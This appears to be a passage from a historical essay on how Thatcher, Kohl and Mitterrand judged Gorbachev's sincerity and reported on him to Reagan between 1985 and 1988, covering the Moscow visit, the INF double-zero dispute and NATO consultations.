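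In the weeks before Geneva, however, Reagan wanted Thatcher's support more than her judgment. The arms talks had stalled in October, when Washington insisted on an interpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty that would allow it to test SDI in space. NATO's Western European members disagreed with that interpretation, as the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media explains in its introduction to Reagan's letter of 28 October. In that letter, Reagan asked Thatcher to help him present a united Western front to Moscow.

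After Geneva, Reagan had his own impression of Gorbachev. Thatcher could still tell him whether an ally shared it, but she had learned nothing new at first hand. Reagan's national security adviser occasionally briefed her in private on the US-Soviet contacts, which kept her well informed but gave her no independent evidence about Gorbachev.

The Reykjavik summit of October 1986 deeply alarmed Thatcher, who wanted to keep the nuclear deterrent, because Reagan seemed close to agreeing with Gorbachev to abolish strategic nuclear weapons. Reagan held back only because Gorbachev demanded limits on SDI, whose deployment she had argued against at Camp David.

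Thatcher returned to Camp David on 15 November, where she and Reagan issued a declaration affirming the doctrine of deterrence and agreed to approach arms control step by step. The National Security Archive (2013) counts her defence of nuclear weapons among the reasons Reagan and Gorbachev never achieved the breakthrough they had almost reached. This is more plausible as an account of what happened after Reykjavik, since she was not at the summit and the two men failed to agree there because of SDI.

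Reykjavik also made Thatcher wary of her own influence. Cowper-Coles, drawing on the historian Robert Service, reports that she was reluctant to visit Moscow in 1987 because she feared her visit would make it easier for Reagan, whom she thought credulous, to offer Gorbachev still more concessions.

### The visit to Moscow

In February 1987 she prepared for the trip with another seminar at Chequers, titled "The Soviet System under Gorbachev: Terminal Case or Ripe for Revival?" The participants disagreed, and Powell, her private secretary, called the two camps "enthusiasts" and "sceptics". He noted that the enthusiasts were mainly the specialists on the Soviet Union. Seweryn Bialer, an American scholar who stood between the camps, particularly impressed Thatcher. He argued that Gorbachev had to attempt far-reaching reform to keep the Soviet Union a first-rate power. He also thought that economic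 reform was impossible in a communist system without political reform, and that Gorbachev would bypass managers and bureaucrats and appeal directly to the people.

Powell nevertheless recorded broad agreement that "fundamental change was not on the agenda" and that in twenty years the Soviet Union might at best resemble the Yugoslavia of 1987. Brown, one of the enthusiasts, says most of the academic specialists disagreed with this. Powell admitted in a covering letter that his account might be slightly too negative.

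Thatcher arrived in Moscow on Saturday 28 March. After a day of sightseeing, she spent eleven hours over two days in restricted talks with Gorbachev. In Braithwaite's account, this visit was when she stopped suspecting Gorbachev of pursuing the old Soviet aims in a more attractive form. Afterwards, her main fear was that hardliners in the party, army and secret police would defeat his reforms.

Wulzer, in *Anglo-American Relations and Gorbachev's perestroika*, dates Thatcher's conviction much earlier, to Gorbachev's rise to power. But if she had already been convinced in 1985, she would hardly have needed a seminar in 1987 on whether he intended real change.

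Thatcher had much better evidence in Moscow than at Chequers, because some of it did not depend on Gorbachev's word. His government had released many political prisoners. She met Andrei Sakharov and other former dissidents, who supported the reforms and had no obvious reason to flatter Gorbachev. She told them to keep supporting him when the reforms ran into difficulty, because people would feel the hardships long before the benefits.

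Soviet television also broadcast, uncut, an interview of about fifty minutes in which three journalists questioned Thatcher about nuclear deterrence and came off badly. This was only modest evidence of openness, because a government risks less by letting a foreign guest speak freely once than by letting its own citizens do so every day. Still, Gorbachev had allowed something his predecessors had not.

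Gorbachev's private conversation was harder to assess. Over an informal supper, he speculated about paying people more and then charging them for services such as health and education. This was not party doctrine, but he might have said it to please Thatcher.

### The quarrel over nuclear weapons

Thatcher and Gorbachev argued from the start of their main talks. The National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and Margaret Thatcher*, a Soviet record, opens with Gorbachev complaining about a speech she had given at Torquay nine days earlier. He said it had reminded him of the 1940s and 1950s, and that he had even wondered whether she would cancel her visit. Thatcher answered that the Soviet Union still held to a doctrine of communist world domination. Gorbachev denied that any such doctrine existed, and when she offered to produce quotations, he told her to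 do so.

Her most telling argument was that the British had wrongly believed in 1968 that the loss of prestige would deter Moscow from invading Czechoslovakia. "We do not want to make that mistake again," she said. She also cited the invasions of Hungary and Afghanistan, and asked why Soviet troops should hesitate next time. On Afghanistan, she told him that if a foreign army occupied her own country, she would join the guerrillas.

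They disagreed most sharply about nuclear weapons, which Thatcher called "the most powerful and most terrible guarantee of peace" that the century had invented. She said the Soviet Union had possessed more weapons than Hitler, and he had attacked it anyway. She argued that anyone could go to the Library of Congress and read how to make a bomb, so if the existing nuclear powers gave up their bombs, other countries would race to be the first to have one. She also feared that removing nuclear weapons from Europe bit by bit would leave it exposed to superior Soviet conventional and chemical forces.

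Gorbachev replied that Thatcher's position was obstructing real disarmament, and asked how Britain would look if it built up its forces while the superpowers halved theirs. When she asked which was better, a small number of nuclear weapons or the risk of a terrible war without them, he replied, "So what should we do, leave one atomic bomb each?" She answered that the principle mattered, not the number. At one point he accused her of being ready to accept the risk of nuclear war. Chernyaev saw her blush. She would not let Gorbachev speak, and eventually both were interrupting and repeating themselves.

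Thatcher recommended Gorbachev to other people even though she thought his main aim in arms control was dangerous. She could believe that he sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and worry more because of it.

She was less discreet about Washington and, as in 1984, told Gorbachev where she and Reagan disagreed. She said the hopes raised at Reykjavik of eliminating nuclear weapons had never been realistic. If the superpowers had destroyed their ballistic missiles, as the Americans proposed, she said, the United States would have needed three times the money and three times as many submarines to replace them with cruise missiles. She told him she had asked the Americans whether they seriously thought Congress would agree.

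Gorbachev told the Politburo that Thatcher was sure the Soviet Union had not given up the Brezhnev Doctrine, its claim to a right to intervene in other communist countries, and that "We can't just brush it aside." The National Security Archive's editors think that her account of Western fears contributed to a more defensive Soviet military doctrine and quite likely to concessions on INF. The Politburo discussions show that her views reached the Soviet leadership, but not how much they influenced Gorbachev, who already wanted to spend less on defence and was looking for arguments to use on his colleagues.

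Gorbachev described her differently to other visitors. Stroilov (2013), in *The Kremlin's secret Margaret Thatcher files*, quotes him telling Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe that June that she was "the vanguard of the imperialist policy". In April he had told Hafez al-Assad of Syria that she would not say a word of criticism of Reagan, which was hard to reconcile with her remarks about Reykjavik. Stroilov takes this as evidence that Gorbachev was two-faced. It is certainly a reason to give little weight to anything he said about her, even to the Politburo, since he had a different purpose with each audience.

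### Her report to Reagan

Thatcher wrote to Reagan as soon as she got home. Her letter of 1 April, in the Reagan Library's White House folder *Important History Pre-1987*, is a better piece of reporting than her paper of December 1984. She discussed separately whether Gorbachev was sincere, how much power he had and what the West would gain if he succeeded, questions that officials in Washington often confused.

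Thatcher wrote that Gorbachev was determined to press ahead with reform and talked about his aims "with almost messianic fervour". But some of his ideas seemed simplistic to her, and she doubted that he was ready for fundamental change. The visit had ended any doubt she had that he truly believed in communism. She thought he was "very firmly in the saddle", and had noticed how his prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, deferred to him. She was convinced that the West should encourage him, especially in opening up Soviet society, and cited Sakharov's view that an open society is safer for its neighbours.

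Thatcher was much less impressed by Gorbachev's foreign policy. She had told him that the West was still waiting for signs of change abroad. On Afghanistan she found little new thinking, though the Soviet leaders were "thrashing around looking for a way out". She thought he was "patently" aiming to remove nuclear weapons from Europe. She also thought she had moved him towards accepting in practice the step-by-step approach that she and Reagan had agreed at Camp David. She did not mention what she had said to him about Reykjavik.

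Thatcher also wrote in the letter that Gorbachev seemed genuinely anxious for an INF agreement, and that she saw "a pretty reasonable prospect" of one that met Western requirements by the end of the year. Reagan could check this prediction against events. He and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December.

This document is more guarded than Braithwaite's account of Thatcher's conversion suggests. The visit convinced her that Gorbachev meant to change his own country, but in April 1987 she was still waiting to see whether he would change its behaviour towards others.

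### How the White House read her

The week before Thatcher was due in Washington on 17 July 1987, Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, sent the president two pages on her view of Gorbachev as weekend reading. Fritz Ermarth, a Soviet specialist on the NSC staff, had drafted them. They are a rare record of American officials deciding how far to believe her.

Carlucci called the view of Gorbachev in Thatcher's letter "somewhat paradoxical". She thought Gorbachev was sincere and politically courageous in his reforms, but also a skilful and even dangerous challenger of the West, and a convinced communist who was naive about his own system. Carlucci praised this last judgment as very perceptive. He also noted that Reagan already shared her belief that a more productive Soviet Union would have to be more liberal, so on that point her letter could only have confirmed the president's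 view.

Carlucci wrote that Thatcher's praise of Gorbachev was "no cause for quarrel", but he discounted it. He thought she praised Gorbachev partly for domestic reasons and partly because he had greatly impressed her in person. In Carlucci's view, she was helping to make Gorbachev the "media darling" that she herself found dangerous by giving him the reputation of a true reformer, and he "hasn't really earned this label fully". Apart from some freedom for culture and the press, which Moscow could take back, Gorbachev had so far produced only words, plans and general decrees.

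The other problem was that Thatcher wanted the West to encourage Gorbachev but did not explain how to do so without making premature concessions. Carlucci's answer was to make only those concessions that American interests justified, broadcast Western values into the Soviet Union, resist Soviet control of other countries and applaud real reform when it came. He doubted that Thatcher would disagree with any of this, and judging by her letter, he was probably right. The exchange fits Wulzer's general conclusion that London and Washington assessed Gorbachev differently but converged in policy, though here even their assessments were fairly close.

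At least one contributor to the folder was less accommodating. An outline in it, with no author or date, includes the question of whether the more efficient Soviet Union Gorbachev wanted would be good for the United States, with the answer "Absolutely not!"

Carlucci gave Reagan a longer, six-page paper on nuclear deterrence, which was what Thatcher actually wanted to discuss. The planned INF treaty would remove land-based missiles with ranges above about 500 kilometres. Thatcher had told Reagan there was a good chance of such a treaty, but she opposed any negotiated cuts in the shorter-range weapons that would remain, because the Warsaw Pact had 50,000 tanks to NATO's 20,000. She had suggested compensating for the treaty by sending more American bombers to Europe and assigning ships with cruise missiles to NATO off the Norwegian coast. The staff thought her fears were unfounded and advised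 Reagan to reassure her without promising anything specific.

### Brize Norton and the last visit to Reagan

On 7 December 1987 Gorbachev stopped for a short meeting at Brize Norton, a Royal Air Force base near Oxford, on his way to sign the treaty in Washington. He had recently damaged his reputation abroad and with liberals at home by removing Boris Yeltsin, an impatient reformer, from the Moscow party leadership.

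According to the Soviet record that Brown uses, Gorbachev was franker than before. He said his country had still not got beyond "the Stalinist system of administrative government", and that even the Politburo did not agree on everything. Thatcher answered that her cabinet did not either. She compared his reforms to her own, which had also met opposition before people saw the advantages.

The accounts differ over Afghanistan. Braithwaite writes that Gorbachev refused to comment on it. In the Soviet record, he tells Thatcher that the political decision to end the Soviet military presence has already been made, and that the timing depends on when the Americans stop interfering. If that record is right, he told her of the decision about two months before he publicly confirmed the withdrawal.

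Thatcher and Gorbachev argued about nuclear weapons again. To make SDI less alarming to Moscow, she proposed a longer commitment to the ABM Treaty, which the United States or the Soviet Union could leave at six months' notice. Both could then be certain of negotiations before either deployed a defence. She also suggested that the two countries exchange information about their research, now that Gorbachev had publicly admitted to similar Soviet work. In *TV Interview for ITN (talks with Gorbachev at Brize Norton)*, the reporter suggested that she had come away with no answer on SDI and no promises on conventional weapons or Afghanistan. She replied that years of such talks had built the confidence that made a treaty possible.

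Before Gorbachev left, Thatcher asked him to tell her how his meeting with Reagan went. He agreed, adding, "Then you may compare it with what your American friends say," a comparison few people outside the American and Soviet governments could make.

In November 1988 Thatcher was the last foreign visitor Reagan received at the White House, and she told American reporters that the Cold War was over. By then she could point to more than Gorbachev's manner, since the INF treaty was in force and Soviet troops were leaving Afghanistan. But the Soviet army was still in Eastern Europe, and Gorbachev did not announce his large troop cuts at the United Nations until three weeks later. In 1987 she had been waiting for signs of change in Soviet conduct abroad, but now she went further than many officials in Washington in judging that the change had come.

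### Was she too attached to him?

Cradock, Thatcher's foreign policy adviser, thought she had become "dangerously attached to Gorbachev in his domestic role" and called her "an agent of influence in both directions". In intelligence work, an agent of influence is someone who uses a respected position to advance another government's interests. Brown quotes the charge in The American and calls Cradock's misgivings "ill-judged". Brown argues that without arms agreements and a much better international atmosphere, the Soviet military and its allies in the party would have stopped Gorbachev from reforming so quickly, and would have removed him in 1989 rather than let Eastern Europe go.

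This is a good defence of Thatcher's policy, but it does not quite answer Cradock, because an adviser can be too fond of someone and still be right to support him. Brown had also recommended Gorbachev to Thatcher, and Cradock had doubted in early 1987 that far-reaching change was possible, so each man had an earlier judgment to defend.

The documents only partly support Cradock. Thatcher told Reagan that Gorbachev's ideas were simplistic and his aims in Europe unacceptable, and she argued with Gorbachev about deterrence at every meeting, which a captive of his charm would not have done. But Cradock's complaint concerned Gorbachev's domestic role, and her sympathy for him there did grow. At Brize Norton she treated his struggle as a version of her own. *Learning from the End of the Cold War* (Brown, 2020) recounts that in September 1988 she told Braithwaite that if Michael Dukakis won the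 American election, "Gorbachev will be my only friend left". She was probably joking, at least in part. Still, Reagan had good reason to trust her more on arms control, where she resisted Gorbachev, than on the prospects for perestroika, his reform programme, which she badly wanted to succeed.

Cradock's phrase "in both directions" is accurate but less damaging than he makes it sound. Thatcher pressed Gorbachev to accept the West's step-by-step approach and Reagan to encourage Soviet reform, and both men knew she was talking to the other.

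### What each side gained

Gorbachev saw Thatcher as a way to reach Washington and learn what officials there thought. He told his advisers that she mattered in her own right but also stood for "both the US and the European direction". When his own channels to the Americans were blocked, she could tell him how the mood in Washington was changing. Her public support helped him at home, and praise from the Iron Lady made him harder for other Western governments to dismiss. After the Moscow visit he told the Politburo that she had promised to speak up for perestroika, and that this probably irritated the Americans.

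Thatcher helped Reagan by defending Western policy to Gorbachev in person and on Soviet television, where no American official could have expected such a welcome. Her support for talking to Moscow also helped Shultz against Weinberger and the CIA. She was so plainly anti-communist that she could support talks without losing the respect of either camp.

Thatcher became more important than Britain's military and economic power could have made her. Before the Moscow visit, she had hoped to be Gorbachev's main interpreter to the West until Moscow and Washington resumed normal contact. Each successful summit between Reagan and Gorbachev brought that role closer to its end.

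## Kohl, Mitterrand and the NATO consultations, 1985 to 1988

Thatcher told Reagan that Gorbachev was worth talking to, but American officials would have heard different views in Bonn and Paris. In Bonn, Kohl was still warning people against Gorbachev in the spring of 1987, while his foreign minister, Genscher, wanted the West to put Gorbachev to the test. Mitterrand urged both superpowers to negotiate but was slow to believe in Gorbachev.

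### Trusted in Washington, snubbed in Moscow

Kohl earned American trust by accepting the new missiles. On his first visit to Washington as chancellor, in November 1982, he told Reagan and Shultz that West Germany would deploy them even if every other European country backed out. Geiger explains in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* that this overturned a central rule of West German policy, which was never to stand alone in accepting new weapons. Kohl's pledge surprised even his staff.

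In June 1983 Kohl and Vice President Bush went to Krefeld to celebrate three hundred years of German emigration to America. Protesters cut off the electricity during the ceremony and attacked their motorcade, and the two men were trapped in an underground garage for several minutes. Bush joked that it was like Chicago, and told Reagan afterwards that they must be "sympathetic to Kohl's problems". Geiger considers the incident a milestone in the trust between Bush and Kohl.

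Moscow punished Kohl over the same missiles. A German official found Kohl's first conversation with Gorbachev, on 14 March 1985, "unusually sharp". When Kohl wrote to Gorbachev that August, neither Gorbachev nor Eduard Shevardnadze, who had just replaced Gromyko as foreign minister, would accept the letter in person, so the Germans had to give it to a deputy minister. Gorbachev replied but ignored Kohl's invitation to visit West Germany.

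Gorbachev did receive other Germans. He met Willy Brandt, chairman of the opposition Social Democrats, in May 1985 and Genscher in July 1986. In the Soviet record of the Genscher meeting, the Gorbachev Foundation's *Беседа М.С. Горбачева с министром иностранных дел ФРГ Г.-Д. Геншером* (1986), he begins by remarking how long it has been since he met West German leaders, though he was largely responsible for the delay.

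Genscher therefore had better access to the Soviet leaders than Kohl, who hardly knew Gorbachev, but Washington trusted Kohl more. Genscher had a reputation for wanting to believe the Soviet leaders, and officials in Washington used "Genscherism" as a term of abuse for being too accommodating to Moscow. A German magazine quoted Richard Burt, by then the American ambassador in Bonn, calling Genscher a "slippery man", though Burt disowned the remark in a letter to him.

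### The Goebbels remark

Kohl's best-known judgment of Gorbachev appeared in Newsweek in October 1986, shortly after the Reykjavik summit and in the same week Kohl visited Washington. Kohl said he was not a fool and did not consider Gorbachev a liberal. He called Gorbachev "a modern communist leader who understands public relations" and added that Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, was an expert in public relations too.

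The Soviet ambassador asked for an explanation. A government spokesman, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Apparently Compares Gorbachev and Goebbels*, said Kohl had meant only that successful public relations are no measure of the quality of the policy behind them. On 6 November Kohl reported to parliament on his talks in Washington (*Zusammenarbeit im Bündnis*, 1986), and at the same sitting he insisted that Newsweek had distorted his words. The magazine then played its tape to reporters. On it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kohl's Denial Conflicts With Newsweek Tape*, Kohl says that Goebbels was an expert at public relations too, and somebody laughs. Newsweek's bureau chief said Kohl's press spokesman had read the transcript before publication and suggested only adding a phrase to explain to Americans who Goebbels was.

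The spokesman's argument was sound, whatever Kohl had meant. A skilled propagandist can be just as persuasive when he is lying, so Gorbachev's success with Western audiences was weak evidence that he was sincere. Thatcher had made a similar point at Camp David when she said that charming adversaries were more dangerous. But the argument gave Washington no reason to think Gorbachev was insincere, and Kohl had little evidence of his own.

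Geiger suggests that frustration at Moscow's snubs may have contributed to Kohl's comparison of Gorbachev to a Nazi. Gorbachev had held one hostile meeting with Kohl and left an invitation from him unanswered. Thatcher, who reported that she liked Gorbachev, had spent an afternoon in good-humoured argument with him. An American who heard both reports would have learned more about which allies Moscow was courting that year than about what Gorbachev intended.

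### What Kohl told the Americans

Kohl was harsher about Gorbachev in private. The Institute for Contemporary History's *The Year of Disarmament* describes a collection of 381 documents from 1987 that the institute edited for the German foreign ministry. A Der Spiegel report on the documents, republished by Yerepouni News, shows Kohl criticising Gorbachev to other leaders throughout the year. Speaking to Shultz, he contrasted Gorbachev, whom he thought "cold and rational", with Hitler and his "pathological traits". Kohl saw this as the main difference between the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany.

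Kohl also warned the Americans that Gorbachev was hoping for a "fool" in the White House who would make the United States more isolationist. Moscow could then, Kohl said, get its way in Europe with the help of the Social Democrats and the Greens. He thought it "absurd" that people had nominated Gorbachev for the Nobel Peace Prize, and claimed that Gorbachev was popular in Germany only because Moscow was spending "considerable amounts of money" to influence opinion.

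These warnings mostly concerned Gorbachev's aims. A cold and rational leader might well keep a treaty that suited him, so Kohl could have been right about the aims even if Gorbachev was honest about missiles. Kohl also had a party interest in giving the warnings, because any popular Soviet leader who offered disarmament would have helped his opponents at home, the Social Democrats and the Greens. He would probably have warned against a sincere reformer almost as readily as against a fraud, so Washington could learn little from his warnings about Gorbachev's sincerity.

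### Genscher at Davos

Kohl and Genscher won the federal election of January 1987, but Kohl's Christian Democrats lost votes while Genscher's small liberal party, the Free Democrats, gained votes. A week later, on 1 February, Genscher told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the West should "take Gorbachev at his word". He argued that the Soviet Union was plainly changing, and that the West should cooperate and so force Gorbachev to prove he was serious, rather than wait to see what the changes meant.

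Genscher's approach required less trust in Gorbachev than his critics thought. If the West accepted Gorbachev's offers, he would have to either carry them out, which would require sacrifices, or back away and show that he had been bluffing. But the West risked losing something before it knew which he would do, so the approach was better suited to agreements that inspectors could check than to loans.

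The speech raised Genscher's standing in Moscow but lowered it further among his allies. Konrad Seitz, who wrote it, recalled that members of a NATO policy group thought it went too far. Jean-Bernard Raimond, the conservative French foreign minister, told Genscher that France would watch Gorbachev with "double alertness", noting every improvement but conceding nothing in return for mere promises. In April, West Germany's ambassador in Washington included the attitude to Soviet reform among the subjects on which the West German and American governments disagreed, according to the *Dokumentenverzeichnis*, the list of documents in the German collection for 1987.

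Franz Josef Strauß, who led the Christian Social Union (CSU), the Bavarian sister party of Kohl's Christian Democrats, proposed a stricter test. He wrote a week after the Davos speech that the real proof of Soviet sincerity would be a withdrawal from Afghanistan, a step that an insincere leadership would have been unlikely to take. But like Reagan, Strauß asked for deeds and then gave great weight to a conversation. In December 1987 he flew to Moscow, talked to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze, and came home convinced that serious changes were under way. Gorbachev did not publicly confirm the withdrawal until February 1988.

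### The missiles Kohl wanted to keep

The main quarrel in Bonn in 1987 was more about weapons than Gorbachev's character. It began with the zero option of 1981, under which NATO would deploy no new missiles in Europe if Moscow scrapped its own. Kohl's predecessor, Helmut Schmidt, wanted the offer to calm the West German peace movement. Weinberger and Perle supported it at the Pentagon because they expected Moscow to refuse. According to Yerepouni News, Kohl apparently backed it for the same reason and privately called it a "mistake". Even a government that did not want an agreement could have made this offer, and then Gorbachev began to accept it.

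The zero option covered missiles with ranges between 1,000 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover those with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, in which the Soviet Union had a large advantage. Genscher wanted to abolish both classes, a plan diplomats called the "double zero". Kohl would accept the loss of the longer-range missiles but wanted both sides to keep some of the shorter-range ones, at a lower, equal level.

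Kohl's defence minister, Manfred Wörner, argued against the double zero in a letter to him on 19 April 1987. He wrote that NATO's deterrent depended on threatening Soviet territory, and that the double zero would remove the land-based missiles in Europe that could reach it. He also warned that Warsaw Pact superiority in tanks and troops would matter more. Most of the remaining land-based nuclear weapons would have ranges under 500 kilometres and could explode only in East or West Germany. Wörner's colleagues reduced this to a slogan: the shorter the range, the deadlier for the Germans.

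These arguments held even if Gorbachev was sincere. If he really wanted to rid Europe of nuclear weapons, West Germany would be in that exposed position even sooner. Thatcher had the same fear, although she thought much better of him. An American official would therefore have been wrong to treat Kohl's resistance to the treaty as an opinion on whether Gorbachev would honour it.

Kohl anticipated the Soviet offer to abolish the shorter-range missiles. In a letter to Reagan on 7 April, Kohl (1987) suggested that the West might stop asking for limits on these missiles if it wanted to avoid a dispute over abolishing them. Moscow proposed abolition to Shultz a week later. Kohl then tried to build European opposition. On 6 May he asked Wilfried Martens, the Belgian prime minister, to join him in requesting new American missiles for Europe. He hoped to win over the Italians next, and told his staff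 to keep the record from Genscher's ministry.

Kohl soon lost his potential allies. In mid-May the British defence minister announced that Britain would accept the double zero on certain conditions, a reversal that Geiger attributes mainly to the British election in June. Italy followed within days. On 15 May, without telling Genscher or NATO, Kohl's office declared that the Geneva talks should cover every weapon with a range up to 1,000 kilometres. The next morning some newspapers reported that Kohl opposed the zero option and others that he wanted a total one. His party did badly in two state elections that weekend, and on 1 June his government accepted the double zero.

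### The retreat over the Pershing IA

The West German air force also had 72 Pershing IA missiles, with a range of about 750 kilometres and American-controlled nuclear warheads. Gassert, in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, notes that these missiles dated from the 1960s and were quickly losing their military use, but still had political and symbolic value. They gave West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons of its own, a share in NATO's. From late April Moscow insisted that a treaty must include them, although the talks had always covered only American and Soviet weapons.

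Reagan promised Kohl on 8 June that the question was "now off the table". But in July the West German ambassador in Washington warned that Shultz might give up the missiles anyway, and American negotiators in Geneva hinted heavily that they wanted Bonn to solve the problem for them. Shevardnadze complained to Genscher that the Americans called the missiles German while the Germans called the warheads American, so Moscow could negotiate with neither. He asked whether it would help if the Soviet Union also gave up the 100 longer-range warheads it had planned to keep in Asia, and two weeks later Gorbachev gave them up.

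Genscher had already weakened Kohl's position. On 2 June, the day after the coalition agreed to keep the Pershing IAs out of the talks, he told an East German visitor in confidence that he would not mind losing the missiles. He could be sure that Moscow would hear of it. On 18 August the Soviet ambassador visited Genscher, who was on holiday in the south of France, and suggested that Bonn take the initiative. Genscher won over several of Kohl's colleagues before he approached Kohl.

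On 26 August Kohl announced that West Germany would dismantle the missiles if the INF treaty took effect. He had consulted neither his NATO allies nor the CSU. The announcement took Washington completely by surprise, and CSU leaders accused him of breaking a promise and withdrew their ministers from the cabinet for some weeks. Kohl said he had resigned himself to "the security policy of Hans-Dietrich Genscher".

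Kohl retreated under pressure from his coalition, his voters and the Americans, so his decision does not show that he had come to trust Gorbachev. It did give Moscow better evidence about Kohl, because it caused a serious quarrel inside his own camp. Shevardnadze told Genscher in September that the leaders in Bonn would deserve some of the credit if the treaty came about. Gorbachev wrote less graciously that Kohl had done what the Europeans "were entitled to expect from West Germany".

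### Kohl goes to Moscow

Relations improved quickly after that. In October 1987 Vadim Zagladin, a senior official of the Soviet Central Committee, told Genscher that the Politburo now thought West Germany more important to the Soviet Union. According to the German record, *Gespräch zwischen Genscher und Sagladin* (Heyken, 1987), Zagladin proposed that the two sides start planning a meeting between Gorbachev and Kohl, which would come "after a difficult period".

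Kohl visited Moscow from 24 to 27 October 1988. He had promised to bring up the Berlin Wall and German reunification, but the Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov dismissed the subject, asking who could tell what would happen in fifty or a hundred years. According to Time's *A Toast*, Kohl had to settle for a vague and unconfirmed announcement that by the end of the year Moscow would free everyone the West considered a political prisoner. Even so, he now seemed to side with those who thought helping Gorbachev was worth the risks.

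Geiger dates the change to 1987, when in his view the two leaders "learned the hard way how they could trust each other". Kohl had other reasons to change his mind. By October 1988 the INF treaty was in force, Soviet troops were leaving Afghanistan, and Moscow had stopped snubbing him. West European bankers were arranging $7 billion in credits for the Soviet Union, and West German exporters wanted the business. Because all this happened within about a year, it is hard to say how much of the change came from evidence about Gorbachev and how much from better treatment and the prospect of trade.

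Kohl changed his mind about Gorbachev after Gorbachev had acted, when Washington could see the treaty and the withdrawal for itself. A former doubter is usually more persuasive than an enthusiast, but Kohl's new opinion would have been more useful in 1986, when the Americans had little to go on but Gorbachev's words.

### Mitterrand's advice to Reagan

Mitterrand earned credit with the Americans in January 1983, when he told the West German parliament that NATO should deploy its missiles. Most of his fellow socialists in Germany opposed deployment, and Washington might have expected him to be soft on Moscow because he was a Socialist who had Communist ministers in his government until 1984. Thatcher's anti-communism similarly lent weight to her praise of Gorbachev.

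Wenkel's *Resuming European Détente and European Integration* describes Mitterrand as a bridge-builder who explained each superpower to the other. In February 1984 he urged Bush to "get the Russians used to dialogue again". On 22 March he advised Reagan not to give up or concede anything, and to be in a good psychological position when the Soviets wanted to talk. He said signs mattered as much as substance, mainly because of Soviet dignity. Reagan wrote in his diary that Mitterrand's views were "most informative" and had "confirmed some thoughts I've been having".

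This shows Reagan valued Mitterrand's opinion of the Soviets, but the conversation took place a year before Gorbachev came to power. Mitterrand was advising Reagan on how to handle any Soviet leader, and the advice would have been just as useful with one who was lying. Reagan's note also suggests he already agreed.

Mitterrand wanted talks partly because confrontation between the superpowers left France little room for its own policy in Eastern Europe. He also liked to present France as Moscow's natural first contact. He told Reagan that the Soviets wanted to negotiate with Washington on the substance but found it "more convenient" to start with France. A few months later he told Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, that no other West European country could have a meaningful dialogue with the Russians.

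### Paris, New York and Moscow

Gorbachev chose Paris for his first visit to a Western capital as Soviet leader, in October 1985. He proposed separate talks with France and Britain about their nuclear forces. Mitterrand declined, as he had rejected earlier Soviet demands to count French weapons in the Geneva talks. France relied on those weapons for its independence, and he would not let Moscow and Washington bargain over them. Before the Geneva summit, the CIA predicted that Mitterrand might urge Washington to take a detailed Soviet offer on missiles seriously, but would dismiss any that included French forces before the superpowers had made massive cuts. This firm limit made him unlikely to recommend a Soviet proposal to Washington merely to please Moscow, at least where it affected France.

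In July 1986 Mitterrand met Reagan and Gorbachev within days of each other. The Reagan Library's *Trip to New York. President Reagan Working lunch with President Mitterrand* (1986) records his lunch with Reagan, Shultz and Weinberger on Governors Island on 4 July, during the celebrations for the Statue of Liberty. Three days later he was in the Kremlin, where Gorbachev complained to him about American policy.

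According to the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Conversation Between Mikhail S. Gorbachev and Francois Mitterand* (1986), Gorbachev said that some people in Washington did not really fear Soviet nuclear weapons, since only a madman would use them. He said they feared that his economic plans might succeed, so they wanted to exhaust the Soviet Union in an arms race. Robert Gates expressed the same fear in his CIA memorandum sixteen months later, so Gorbachev had understood part of the American debate well.

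Mitterrand replied that he did not judge the administration as harshly. He said that American arms manufacturers and their friends in the military would not listen to reason, but that politicians and diplomats were more open to Soviet arguments. He described Reagan as a product of his surroundings but "not without common sense and intuition". He suggested that Gorbachev think of the situation as frozen, but said it could well change. He had openly asked the Americans, he said, whether they wanted to let the Soviet Union spend less on weapons and more on its economy, or to wear it out.

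Mitterrand recommended Reagan to Gorbachev much less warmly than Thatcher had. She had called Reagan an honourable man who wanted peace, whereas Mitterrand said that Reagan was sensible and that American positions might evolve. He also agreed with Gorbachev that the administration's assumptions contained "imperial claims". Gorbachev may have found Mitterrand easier to believe because he conceded so much.

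It is much less clear how Mitterrand had described Gorbachev to Reagan over lunch, but he probably had no strong endorsement to give. Wenkel finds that Mitterrand was not completely convinced of Gorbachev's honest intentions until after this visit to Moscow, and that he became a vehement supporter of perestroika only by the end of 1987.

By then France's leaders were divided. Mitterrand's party had lost its parliamentary majority in March 1986, and he had to share power with a conservative government under Jacques Chirac. Chirac's defence minister, André Giraud, called Gorbachev's proposal a "European Munich", after the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Mitterrand privately told Kohl in March 1987 that he would not object to a double zero, but said nothing in public for weeks to avoid embarrassing Kohl. Kohl's party colleagues went to Paris in May hoping for French support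 against the Americans, but Chirac's ministers could not promise it.

Reagan did most of the talking when he telephoned Mitterrand on 11 December 1987, just after Gorbachev's visit to Washington. According to the American record, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Reagan call to Mitterrand* (1987), Reagan said he had spent five hours with Gorbachev and found him very confident, clearly in charge and hard to move on human rights. Mitterrand replied that he had expected as much. Reagan had asked Mitterrand about the Soviets in 1984, but now he had fresh evidence of his own to share.

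### How NATO compared notes

Reagan also consulted the allies as a group. In October 1985, a month before the Geneva summit, he met several of their leaders in New York, though Mitterrand stayed away. After Geneva he flew straight to Brussels to report to the North Atlantic Council. Between these meetings, ambassadors from every member met in the Council at NATO headquarters, and their foreign ministers joined them for larger meetings. A separate Special Consultative Group followed the INF talks, and a smaller group of five sometimes met before or after its full session.

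The *Dokumentenverzeichnis* shows how busy these channels became in 1987. In late February Paul Nitze and Richard Perle discussed Reagan's SDI plans with Kohl and Genscher on successive days, then briefed the Council. In March the American negotiator Maynard Glitman told the group of five how the INF talks were going. Shultz came from Moscow in April to report to an extraordinary meeting of ministers, and Glitman returned in May to explain the new Soviet draft treaty.

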